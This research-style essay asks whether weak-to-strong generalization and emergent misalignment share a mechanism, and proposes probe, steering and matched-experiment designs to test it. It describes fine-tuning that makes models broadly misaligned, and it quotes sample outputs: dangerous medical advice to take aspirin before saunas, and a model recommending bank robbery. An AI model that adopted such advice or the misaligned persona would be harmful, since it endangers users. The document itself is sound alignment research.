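# Testing whether one mechanism explains weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment

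## What are the two results, and why suspect one mechanism?

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment are both results about fine-tuning, in which developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on a small set of examples. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's partly wrong answers becomes more accurate than those answers. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful or wrong answers in one narrow domain starts to give harmful answers in unrelated ones. In both cases, the model learns something other than the literal content of its training data. Both results fit, at least loosely, the explanation that training brought out a concept the model already had. No published study appears to have tested that explanation on both results at once.

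### Learning from a weaker model

The first result comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which models a future problem in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tune it on correct answers to make a weak supervisor, have it label new questions, and fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers and treat its score as the ceiling, roughly the best the large model can do on the task.

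Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this recipe on SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Each item pairs a question with a candidate answer, and the model must output 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, one item asks what the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles are called and offers "respiratory sacs". The correct output is 0, because they are called alveoli. Half the candidates are right, so guessing scores 50%. The supervisor was GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which reached 64.7% after training on correct labels. Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones.

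Burns and colleagues summarize such a triple in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

For the SciQ case this is (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7, or 46%. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the same pair of models had a PGR of only 4%, and a modified training objective that had helped on SciQ lowered it to −11%. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters, the strong model's gain over its supervisor fell from 13.2 points to 4.3, but the PGR stayed almost the same (45%) because there was less of a gap to close.

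Across 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovers about half the performance gap between that weak supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It is not obvious why it should recover any of the gap, since training rewards the strong model for reproducing the weak labels, errors included. With unlimited data, it should copy the supervisor perfectly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. In practice, strong models copy some of the errors, though larger ones copy fewer.

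### Learning from bad advice

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on code with hidden security vulnerabilities. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with bad advice, including medical advice. They generated 6,000 health questions with wrong answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna, and the answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin before each session to thin the blood and advises against humidifiers and saline sprays.

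Such data contains nothing about crime or politics, but the fine-tuned models became misaligned well beyond the subject of their training. For example, when a related model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice in the same domains showed no such change.

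Researchers sample a model's answers to a fixed list of open-ended questions, several per question, and have a second model judge each answer against a rubric. The misaligned-answer rate is the share of answers that score on the bad side of a cut-off. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a five-point scale on which 4 and 5 count as misaligned, and they drew a new answer whenever the model refused, rambled, went off topic or joked. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had the judge score them from 0 to 9, and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. They measured a rate of about 45% after training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad career advice.

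Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions from other domains. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 70 or more. By that standard, 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) were misaligned. The total includes incoherent answers, which Wang and colleagues replace, so the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable. The rate also depends on the questions, and was 38.9% for the same model on nine prompts from a different set.

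The judge model is imperfect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.60 with the judge's scores, which is good enough for comparing groups of answers but rather poor for assessing a single one. Also, a version of GPT-4o without safety training already scored 7% in Wang and colleagues' test before any training on bad advice. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase caused by fine-tuning, on questions and in content outside the training domain, and separate from any loss of ability, and a forecast should aim to predict that increase.

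Studies disagree on how reliably emergent misalignment appears. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned, including models as small as one billion parameters, but in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), even a superficial feature such as the length of the training answers can change how fast a misaligned model recovers.

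### Activations, directions and latents

The proposed explanation concerns the model's internals before fine-tuning, so describing it requires a few terms. A language model processes text as small pieces, called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes activations, to reduce the loss. The loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the training answers.

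Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in this space. For example, researchers can find a direction for misalignment by averaging the activations over many misaligned answers and subtracting the average over many aligned ones. An activation further along this direction looks more like those of misaligned answers. A persona vector is a direction of this sort for a character trait, obtained by prompting the model to act out the trait and then its opposite. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a concept, such as whether an answer is true, from the activations. A concept that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's behaviour, so researchers use steering to check. They add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes and see how much its behaviour changes. The multiple is called the steering strength.

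A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming a concept first. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained one on GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents. They looked for the latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with the top thousand, and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

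### The salience hypothesis

In both experiments, the model could learn at least two things from the training data. GPT-2's labels could teach the strong model which science answers are true (the broad solution) or which answers GPT-2 would label true (the narrow one). Bad medical advice could teach a model to be a malicious or reckless adviser in general, or only to answer medical questions badly. The shared hypothesis is that fine-tuning selects, from the concepts the model already has, the most salient one that fits the data. A concept is more salient the more readily training can draw on it.

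Researchers studying each result arrived at this idea separately. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work when the desired concept is already salient in the strong model, so the labels only have to draw it out. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many characters from its pre-training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong advice amplifies the bad ones because they make the wrong answers more probable. They found that steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona before this fine-tuning lowers its loss on every wrong-advice dataset. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the two lessons directly. A model can learn the narrow one, but training needed an extra penalty to produce it. The general one reached a lower loss and held up better when the experimenters perturbed it.

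The broad solution fits the training data better in emergent misalignment than in weak-to-strong training. A generally malicious adviser would write all of the bad medical advice, but the truth agrees with only about 65% of GPT-2's SciQ labels (assuming GPT-2 is about as accurate on the items it labels as on the test). Copying GPT-2 would match every label. So both fit and salience can favor the broad solution in emergent misalignment, while in weak-to-strong training its salience must make up for a worse fit. A hypothesis that covers both cases has to specify how much salience is needed to offset a given amount of misfit, which neither group has done.

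The two literatures also overlap. About a third of those SciQ labels are wrong, and Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers in a training set were wrong. They also list weak supervision among the ways emergent misalignment could arise in practice. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), misalignment rises with how strongly the original model disbelieves the answers it learns from. Weak labels might therefore make a model slightly misaligned, but the SciQ experiment cannot show this, because Lang and colleagues took each verdict from a two-way output, which produces no text for a judge to score.

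### Same rule or same feature

"One mechanism" can mean two things. On the same-rule reading, fine-tuning favours salient concepts in both experiments, but the concept is truth about science questions in one and a bad character in the other. On the same-feature reading, both results depend on one internal feature. A natural candidate would be something like honest and competent answering, which fine-tuning on weak labels would strengthen and fine-tuning on harmful advice would weaken.

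These two possibilities make different predictions. If only the rule is shared, the salience of truth in the model before fine-tuning should predict PGR, the salience of the bad character should predict the misaligned-answer rate, and the same formula should relate salience to outcome in both cases. A model could be high on one salience and low on the other, and suppressing the bad character during fine-tuning should leave PGR roughly unchanged. If the feature is also shared, one measurement should predict both outcomes, the two kinds of training should move activations along the same line (perhaps in opposite directions), and intervening on that feature should change both PGR and the misaligned-answer rate.

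The same-feature reading is the bolder claim, and the existing evidence gives it mixed support even within emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of one model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked each copy's attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, by how much they contributed to a misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Replacing the top five heads' output with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. But all three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues compared directions across more varied data and found that the medical and financial ones nearly coincide (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), while the medical and insecure-code ones are unrelated (−0.04).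 Removing the code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. If two routes to misalignment need not share a direction, it would be somewhat surprising if misalignment shared one with accuracy on science questions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* also weighs against the same-feature reading, since the compact set of weights it identifies serves many types of harm but is distinct from those behind benign abilities.

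### Why the stories so far are not tests

People currently call a lesson "salient" only once they know that the model learned it. Burns and colleagues recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. We could explain this by saying that human preferences are less salient to the model than scientific truth, but if the figure had been 60%, we could just as easily have said they were more salient. Burns and colleagues list the difference between these tasks as unexplained and ask how to define salience well. The toxic persona latent has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues found it by looking at models that were already misaligned, but steering shows that it does affect behaviour.

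Other accounts fit the same facts. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reports that the strong model's gain is about equal to its disagreement with the weak one. That would hold if the truth were salient, but also if the strong model had better representations overall. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that weak supervision can draw out features from pre-training, but the proof covers a small two-layer network that is assumed to contain the relevant knowledge from the start, and the experiments use only synthetic data. The proof shows that the salience account is coherent, but not that it describes language models.

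Forecasts are harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result of fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, though the persona account now makes that result look natural. Li and colleagues did find that each question's similarity to the training data, measured in the model before fine-tuning, tracks which questions will draw harmful answers afterward. They take this as evidence against the persona account.

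A fair test of the shared hypothesis would first measure how salient the truth and a harmful character are in each of a range of models, before any fine-tuning. Under conditions as similar as possible, one copy of each model would then be trained on weak labels to get a PGR, and another on harmful advice to get a misaligned-answer rate. The results would show whether the early measurements predict both outcomes, and whether one measurement is enough or both are needed.

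## How can a concept's salience be measured before fine-tuning?

Researchers can't observe salience directly, so they have to estimate it from the model before the fine-tuning under study. Three estimates look practical. A linear probe shows how easily the concept can be read from the model's activations. The activity of a matching latent or direction on the training answers shows how strongly the data express the concept, as the model represents it. Steering shows how much the concept changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can apply all three to both truth and a harmful character, but the results may not agree.

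### Reading the concept with a probe

To probe for truth, an experimenter gives the untouched model a few thousand questions with candidate answers, records the activation $h$ at the last token of each item at one layer, and trains a classifier on some of them:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a direction in activation space, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the share of the remaining items, held out for testing, that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a harmful character, the items would be harmful and harmless answers.

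A high score can mean that the concept is easy to read, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags, which a probe can do only by memorizing them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

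$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on the real task} - \text{score on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network can learn almost any task, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. This is the main reason to use linear probes.

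The check needs adapting for truth. If each science question appears only once, a probe can't use random labels on the training items to predict the held-out ones, so every probe will score 50% on the control. The random labels have to follow a pattern that a probe could learn, such as one label per topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when it is patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. AUROC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen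 2.5 7B.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Selectivity is probably safe for comparing one type of probe across models, but not for ranking different types of probe.

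The number of labels a probe needs may be a better measure of salience than its final accuracy. If one concept takes 50 examples to learn and another takes 5,000, the first is plausibly more salient, even if both probes end up at 95% accuracy. So an experimenter should train the probe on increasing numbers of labels and record its accuracy at each size. When Hewitt and Liang cut their training set of about 40,000 sentences, part-of-speech probes became more selective with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real rule took fewer examples to learn than the random tags did. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on, accuracy fell considerably. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and effort into one number, the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message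 is shorter when the labels are easier to predict from the activations.

The held-out items should also include subjects that the probe never saw. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an approximate error rate for a probe that moves to a new context:

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,\alpha\right)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the distance between the average true and average false activation in the new context, $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the spread of the probe's scores there, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The important quantity is $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the concept's directions in the old and new contexts. The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal and have been re-centred for the new context. If $d$ is four times $\sigma_{\text{new}}$, the error is about 2% when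 the directions coincide, 16% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular. A truth probe that works on biology but fails on history would suggest that the model has several local notions of truth and no general one for weak labels to elicit.

### Truth is not always the most prominent feature

A probe trained on correct labels finds truth if it can, but does not show how prominent truth is compared to other concepts. There has been a dispute about exactly this, over probes that use no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". Exactly one of the two is true. The method therefore looks for a direction that assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ adding up to 1, and it discourages the trivial solution of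 0.5 for both. For each pair, the loss is:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair will satisfy the equation, though the paper argues that few features other than truth are likely to be this consistent. One such property is whether the statement contains "Yes", a difference the method removes in advance. If every question came with some character's opinion, another would be whether the answer agrees with that opinion. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) concludes that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after the difference in wording is removed, the next most salient feature may still not be the one we want.

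A model can represent truth clearly enough for a labelled probe to read it almost perfectly, even though another feature is more salient. In weak-to-strong training, the student model could then learn a prominent feature that happens to match the supervisor's mistakes instead of learning truth. Researchers could measure salience by running the unsupervised search from many random starting points and counting how often it ends near the direction that a labelled probe finds. A low count alongside high probe accuracy would mean that truth is readable but not prominent.

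### Finding the concept in the training data

A probe describes the model, but does not tell us whether a particular dataset will draw on the concept. To find out, an experimenter can have the untouched model process each training answer as if it had written it, and record how active a latent is, such as the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Let $z_i(x, y)$ be the average activation of latent $i$ over the tokens of answer $y$ to question $x$. The score for a dataset of $N$ questions is:

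$$A_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ z_i(x_n, y_n^{\text{harmful}}) - z_i(x_n, y_n^{\text{harmless}}) \right]$$

The harmless answers are there because medical text of any kind might activate the latent a little.

Published studies of these latents usually compare models instead of answers. Wang and colleagues compare the original model with its fine-tuned version on the same evaluation prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with a copy fine-tuned on harmless answers from the same domain. Both comparisons require a fine-tuned model, so neither can forecast the effects of fine-tuning. The choice of latent can introduce a subtler form of the same problem. The toxic persona latent was identified using misaligned models, so using it to predict those same models' misalignment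 would be circular. A fair test would use some datasets to choose the latent and others to test its predictions.

Latents are also hard to compare across models, because a latent in one model's sparse autoencoder has no exact counterpart in another's. Persona vectors are easier to compare, because researchers can use the same method on every model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to models without chat training. They describe a character called Alex, who is either malicious or ethical, and have the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 on coherence and on how well it fits the intended character, and the researchers keep those that score above 50 on both. The persona vector at layer $l$ is the difference between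 the average activations of the two groups, $v_l = \bar{h}_l^+ - \bar{h}_l^-$.

Projecting a dataset onto this vector gives a score much like $A_i$:

$$P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ h_l(x_n, y_n) - h_l(x_n, y'_n) \right] \cdot \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

Here $h_l(x, y)$ is the average activation over the answer and $y'$ is a reference answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version that compares each training sample with the base model's own activations to flag samples likely to shift the model's persona. Using the model's own answers as the reference measures how far the data depart from its current behaviour, but also picks up differences in length and style. Using harmless answers from the same generator as the training data would mostly cancel those differences.

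The same calculation works for weak labels, with the truth direction in place of the persona vector and each item's opposite label as the reference. But the resulting score depends on both the salience of truth and the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 65% of items and its mistakes are random, the score will be 0.65 − 0.35 = 30% of the score for correct labels, regardless of the strong model. The score for correct labels is therefore the one to use for comparing models, while dividing the weak-label score by it isolates the effect of the labels.

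### Steering

Steering is the only one of these measurements that tests whether the concept affects behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector they add at layer $l$ to the model's own activations:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

Since $\mu_l$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, $c = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Without this scaling, the same vector would change one model's activations much more than another's, relative to their usual length.

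Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarize the effect as a slope, which they call steerability. The experimenter measures some behaviour $b$ at several values of $c$ and fits a straight line:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k (c_k - \bar{c})(b_k - \bar{b})}{\sum_k (c_k - \bar{c})^2}$$

Tan and colleagues multiplied an unscaled vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and tested each on multiple-choice questions. Their $b$ was the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait minus its raw score for the other answer. For truth, $b$ could be the raw score for the correct answer minus that for the incorrect one. For a harmful character, $b$ could be the misaligned-answer rate or the judge's average score.

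The measured effect of steering depends on which behaviour is tested. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors.

Steering any model hard enough turns its output into nonsense, so the line should cover only doses at which the text stays coherent. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues look for the strongest effect with at most 10% of answers incoherent. This measures a peak instead of a slope, so a model that breaks down early will score low even if it responds sharply to small doses. For a forecast, it seems better to fit the slope over a range where every model in the comparison stays coherent, though that range may be narrow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly kept $c$ fixed for each persona, but had to use 0.2 instead of 0.5 for early versions of the open model Apertus-8B, which otherwise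 lost coherence when steered towards evil.

Steering with any vector of this size could change behaviour somewhat, so the experimenter also has to steer with random vectors of equal length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this, and also built vectors after randomly swapping the "malicious" and "ethical" labels on their texts. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of either control. Vetter and colleagues used a stricter control for latents, steering each of three models with 50 latents drawn at random from those that had shifted most in fine-tuning. The average best misalignment rate was 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they had chosen by meaning.

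Steering vectors can pass these controls and still be unreliable. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models, and on several datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the trait was option A or option B, even though these were balanced when the vectors were built. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly still did when the prompt changed (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B), but the effect was weaker on average. An average slope can hide these problems, so a study should also report the share of inputs on which the effect is reversed and repeat the measurement under several prompts.

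*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a steering vector tends to work when the individual pairs of examples used to compute it point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations form well-separated clusters. Both properties can be checked before any steering, and the absence of either is a warning sign.

Several different vectors for the same concept can steer a model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made "evil" vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each made the model more evil, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. A model therefore has no unique salience score for evil, and anyone who wants to forecast with such a score has to choose beforehand how to make the vector.

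### Why the measurements can disagree

A probe may detect a concept that the model doesn't use. For example, it may identify the decade a text comes from, even if the decade makes no difference to the model's medical advice. Such a concept would have a high AUROC and a flat steering slope.

A latent can also be active without having much effect. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 latents across four models because they had shifted strongly in fine-tuning and seemed relevant to misalignment. Only 25 of them produced misalignment when used for steering, and the size of a latent's shift was unrelated to the size of its steering effect. High activity on harmful training answers might be just as poor a guide to a latent's effect, although that is a different comparison.

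Finally, a concept can be steerable but absent from the data. A model that is easy to steer towards flattery will not necessarily learn to flatter from wrong answers about nosebleeds. Probes and steering measure how available a concept is in the model, while latent activity and projection measure how much the data call for it. The salience hypothesis is about the most salient concept that fits the data, so it needs both. One simple way to combine them is to multiply:

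$$\text{predicted change in behaviour} \approx s \cdot \frac{P}{\mu_l}$$

This is the change we would expect if fine-tuning moved the model's activations along the direction by as much as the training answers differ from the reference answers. Fine-tuning might well move them by some other amount, but the formula gives a falsifiable prediction.

### Comparing layers, models and sizes

Raw scores from different layers can be misleading. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the first layer of ELMo had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points vs. 31.4), probably because the first layer keeps more information about each word's identity, which helps a probe memorize. Model size may cause a similar problem. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which make it easier for a probe to memorize, so accuracy could rise with size even if truth became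 no easier to read. Experimenters should use the same number of labels and the same control task for every model, and could also compress the activations to the same number of dimensions.

Latent activations have no common unit. The autoencoders that Vetter and colleagues used had about 131,000 latents for three of the models and 262,000 for the fourth, and came from different developers. A reasonable fix is to divide each data score by the standard deviation of the same latent, or of the projection onto the same vector, over a fixed set of neutral texts in the same model. For steering, the random directions can supply the scale:

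$$s_{\text{std}} = \frac{s - \text{mean}(s_{\text{random}})}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{random}})}$$

A value of 3 would mean that the concept's slope is three standard deviations above the average for random directions in that model. Estimating the standard deviation well takes dozens of random directions, many more than the three per control that Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran.

Standardized scores will only help forecast which of two models generalizes further from the same data if the scores vary between models. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7B were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14B (rank correlation 0.77), and concluded that steerability is mainly a property of the dataset. The models could still differ enough for steerability to be a useful predictor, because a rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets. If Qwen were half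 as steerable as Llama on every dataset, the rank correlation would be perfect despite the large difference between the models.

The layer has to be chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes, because a model with 40 layers gives 40 versions of every score. If these were independent and unrelated to the outcome, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one correlated with it at the 5% significance level ($1 - 0.95^{40}$). Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the risk is lower in practice, but it is probably still far above 5%. Tan and colleagues avoided this by comparing layers on a separate validation set and then using layer 13 of Llama and layer 21 of Qwen throughout.

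Choosing the layer with a validation set is better than using the same relative depth, such as halfway, in every model. The main steering layers in Vetter and colleagues' four models ranged from layer 11 of 32 to layer 15 of 28, or from about a third of the way through to just over half, and effects outside those layers were much weaker. A validation set is suitable as long as it measures only how well the probe reads or the vector steers, and contains no PGR or misaligned-answer rate from the models under test.

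## What would a matched experiment hold the same on both sides?

Published results on weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment are hard to compare directly. Burns and colleagues started with models that had no chat training and mostly trained them on classification, while studies of emergent misalignment usually train chat models to write advice or code. If a measurement predicted one outcome but not the other, the reason could be the format, the starting model or the amount of training. The design proposed below removes as many of these differences as possible. Most of its parts come from published studies, but nobody appears to have combined them in one experiment.

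### One pool of questions

The questions have to suit both experiments. Weak-to-strong training needs questions with a right answer that someone can check, and emergent misalignment needs questions on which a bad answer could hurt someone. SciQ doesn't meet the second requirement, because a wrong answer to a question such as what the alveoli are called wouldn't hurt anyone. Open-ended requests for advice often don't meet the first. Practical medical questions can meet both. For example, a correct answer to how long to ice a sprained ankle is 15 to 20 minutes at a time, with a cloth between the ice and the skin. One minute is wrong but harmless, while two hours with the ice directly on the skin could cause frostbite.

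For each question, the experimenter would have a language model write three answers: one correct, one wrong but harmless, and one harmful. The main arms would all use these answers, so they would differ only in which answer is paired with which question. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) describe a good way to write the answers. They matched harmful and sound answers to the same prompt for length and hedging, and had the model write the two in separate passes. A model that writes both at once may give them contrasting styles, which the trained model could learn instead of the content. They also used different models to write the training and test data, in case the writer left a recognizable style.

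The weak supervisor learns from the correct answers to one part of the pool. On a second part, it picks whichever of the three answers it gives the highest probability per token, and these picks are the weak labels. They preserve the supervisor's mistakes without its clumsy prose, which would set the weak answers apart from the others. This is less realistic than having the supervisor write its own answers, as the weak models do in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025).

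The experimenter keeps a third part of the pool for probes and steering, and a fourth part for testing. For a sense of scale, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, generated 4,100 training questions and 400 test questions for each of 12 combinations of subject and task. They also removed near-paraphrases, which could otherwise put almost the same question in both sets.

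### The arms

| Arm | Answers in the training set | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The correct answer to every question | Ceiling for accuracy, and baseline for the misaligned-answer rate |
| Weak-label | The weak supervisor's picks | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Random-error | Correct answers, with wrong ones on randomly chosen questions at the supervisor's error rate | Same error rate, but no pattern to imitate |
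| Harmful | The harmful answer to every question | Emergent misalignment |
| Broadly harmful | Harmful answers to questions from many subjects | Ceiling for the misaligned-answer rate |

The experiment needs a random-error arm because PGR depends on how easily the strong model can imitate the supervisor's errors, as well as on how salient the truth is. Burns and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers on a model's activations for SciQ questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could copy its errors exactly and gained little over it. When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. For any one strong model, the salience of truth before training is the same in the weak-label and random-error arms, so a difference between their results would come from the pattern of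 the errors. The random errors should include the same proportion of harmful answers as the supervisor's errors, because a difference in that proportion could by itself make the model in one arm more misaligned.

The correct arm is needed as a baseline because harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, with the same recipe, on secure code. The judge's average alignment score for Qwen3-235B fell from 93.1 to 61.0 after insecure code and to 82.1 after secure code, a drop about a third as large. GPT-4o's score rose slightly after secure code, so the experimenter has to measure the drift from harmless fine-tuning separately in every model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, count a failure as having emerged only if the increase is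 statistically significant and larger than this drift.

One arm could use only the wrong but harmless answers, to separate the effect of falsehood from that of harm. Other arms could vary the share of wrong answers.

### Format, length and training

All arms should use the same format, since Li and colleagues found that the same content caused more misalignment when presented as advice than as function completions.

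Answer length can apparently produce a striking result by itself. *An Emergent Mirage* set out to test whether a model that has become misaligned and recovered will become misaligned again. The researchers had GPT-4o write safe answers to a set of financial questions that already had risky ones, which gave them 6,000 pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. Along the way, they tested it on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each.

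The first round of risky answers made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky answers. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar by changing the safe answers, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again.

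This evidence comes from one model and mostly from one dataset, though the researchers report similar trends with medical advice. Shortening an answer can also change what it conveys, even if the editor tries to keep the meaning. Still, the same artefact could easily arise when comparing weak labels with harmful answers, because careful medical answers tend to include caveats that reckless ones don't need. A longer answer also has more tokens to learn from, so two arms with equal numbers of examples could still get unequal amounts of training. The experimenter should therefore match the lengths of the three answers to each question, perhaps to within 10% of the same number of tokens. Matching only the average lengths would leave a correlation between length and content within the arms that mix answer types.

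The training recipe should also be identical, including the learning rate, the batch size and the choice between updating all the weights and training a small add-on. A change of recipe makes Costa and Vicente's results harder to interpret. They had models answer questionnaires in the role of various characters. Training on insecure code raised the variation between characters by 37% to 112%, while training on bad medical, financial and sports advice raised it by only 4% to 16%. But the training on advice also used a lower learning rate and a larger batch size, so the recipe may explain part of the difference.

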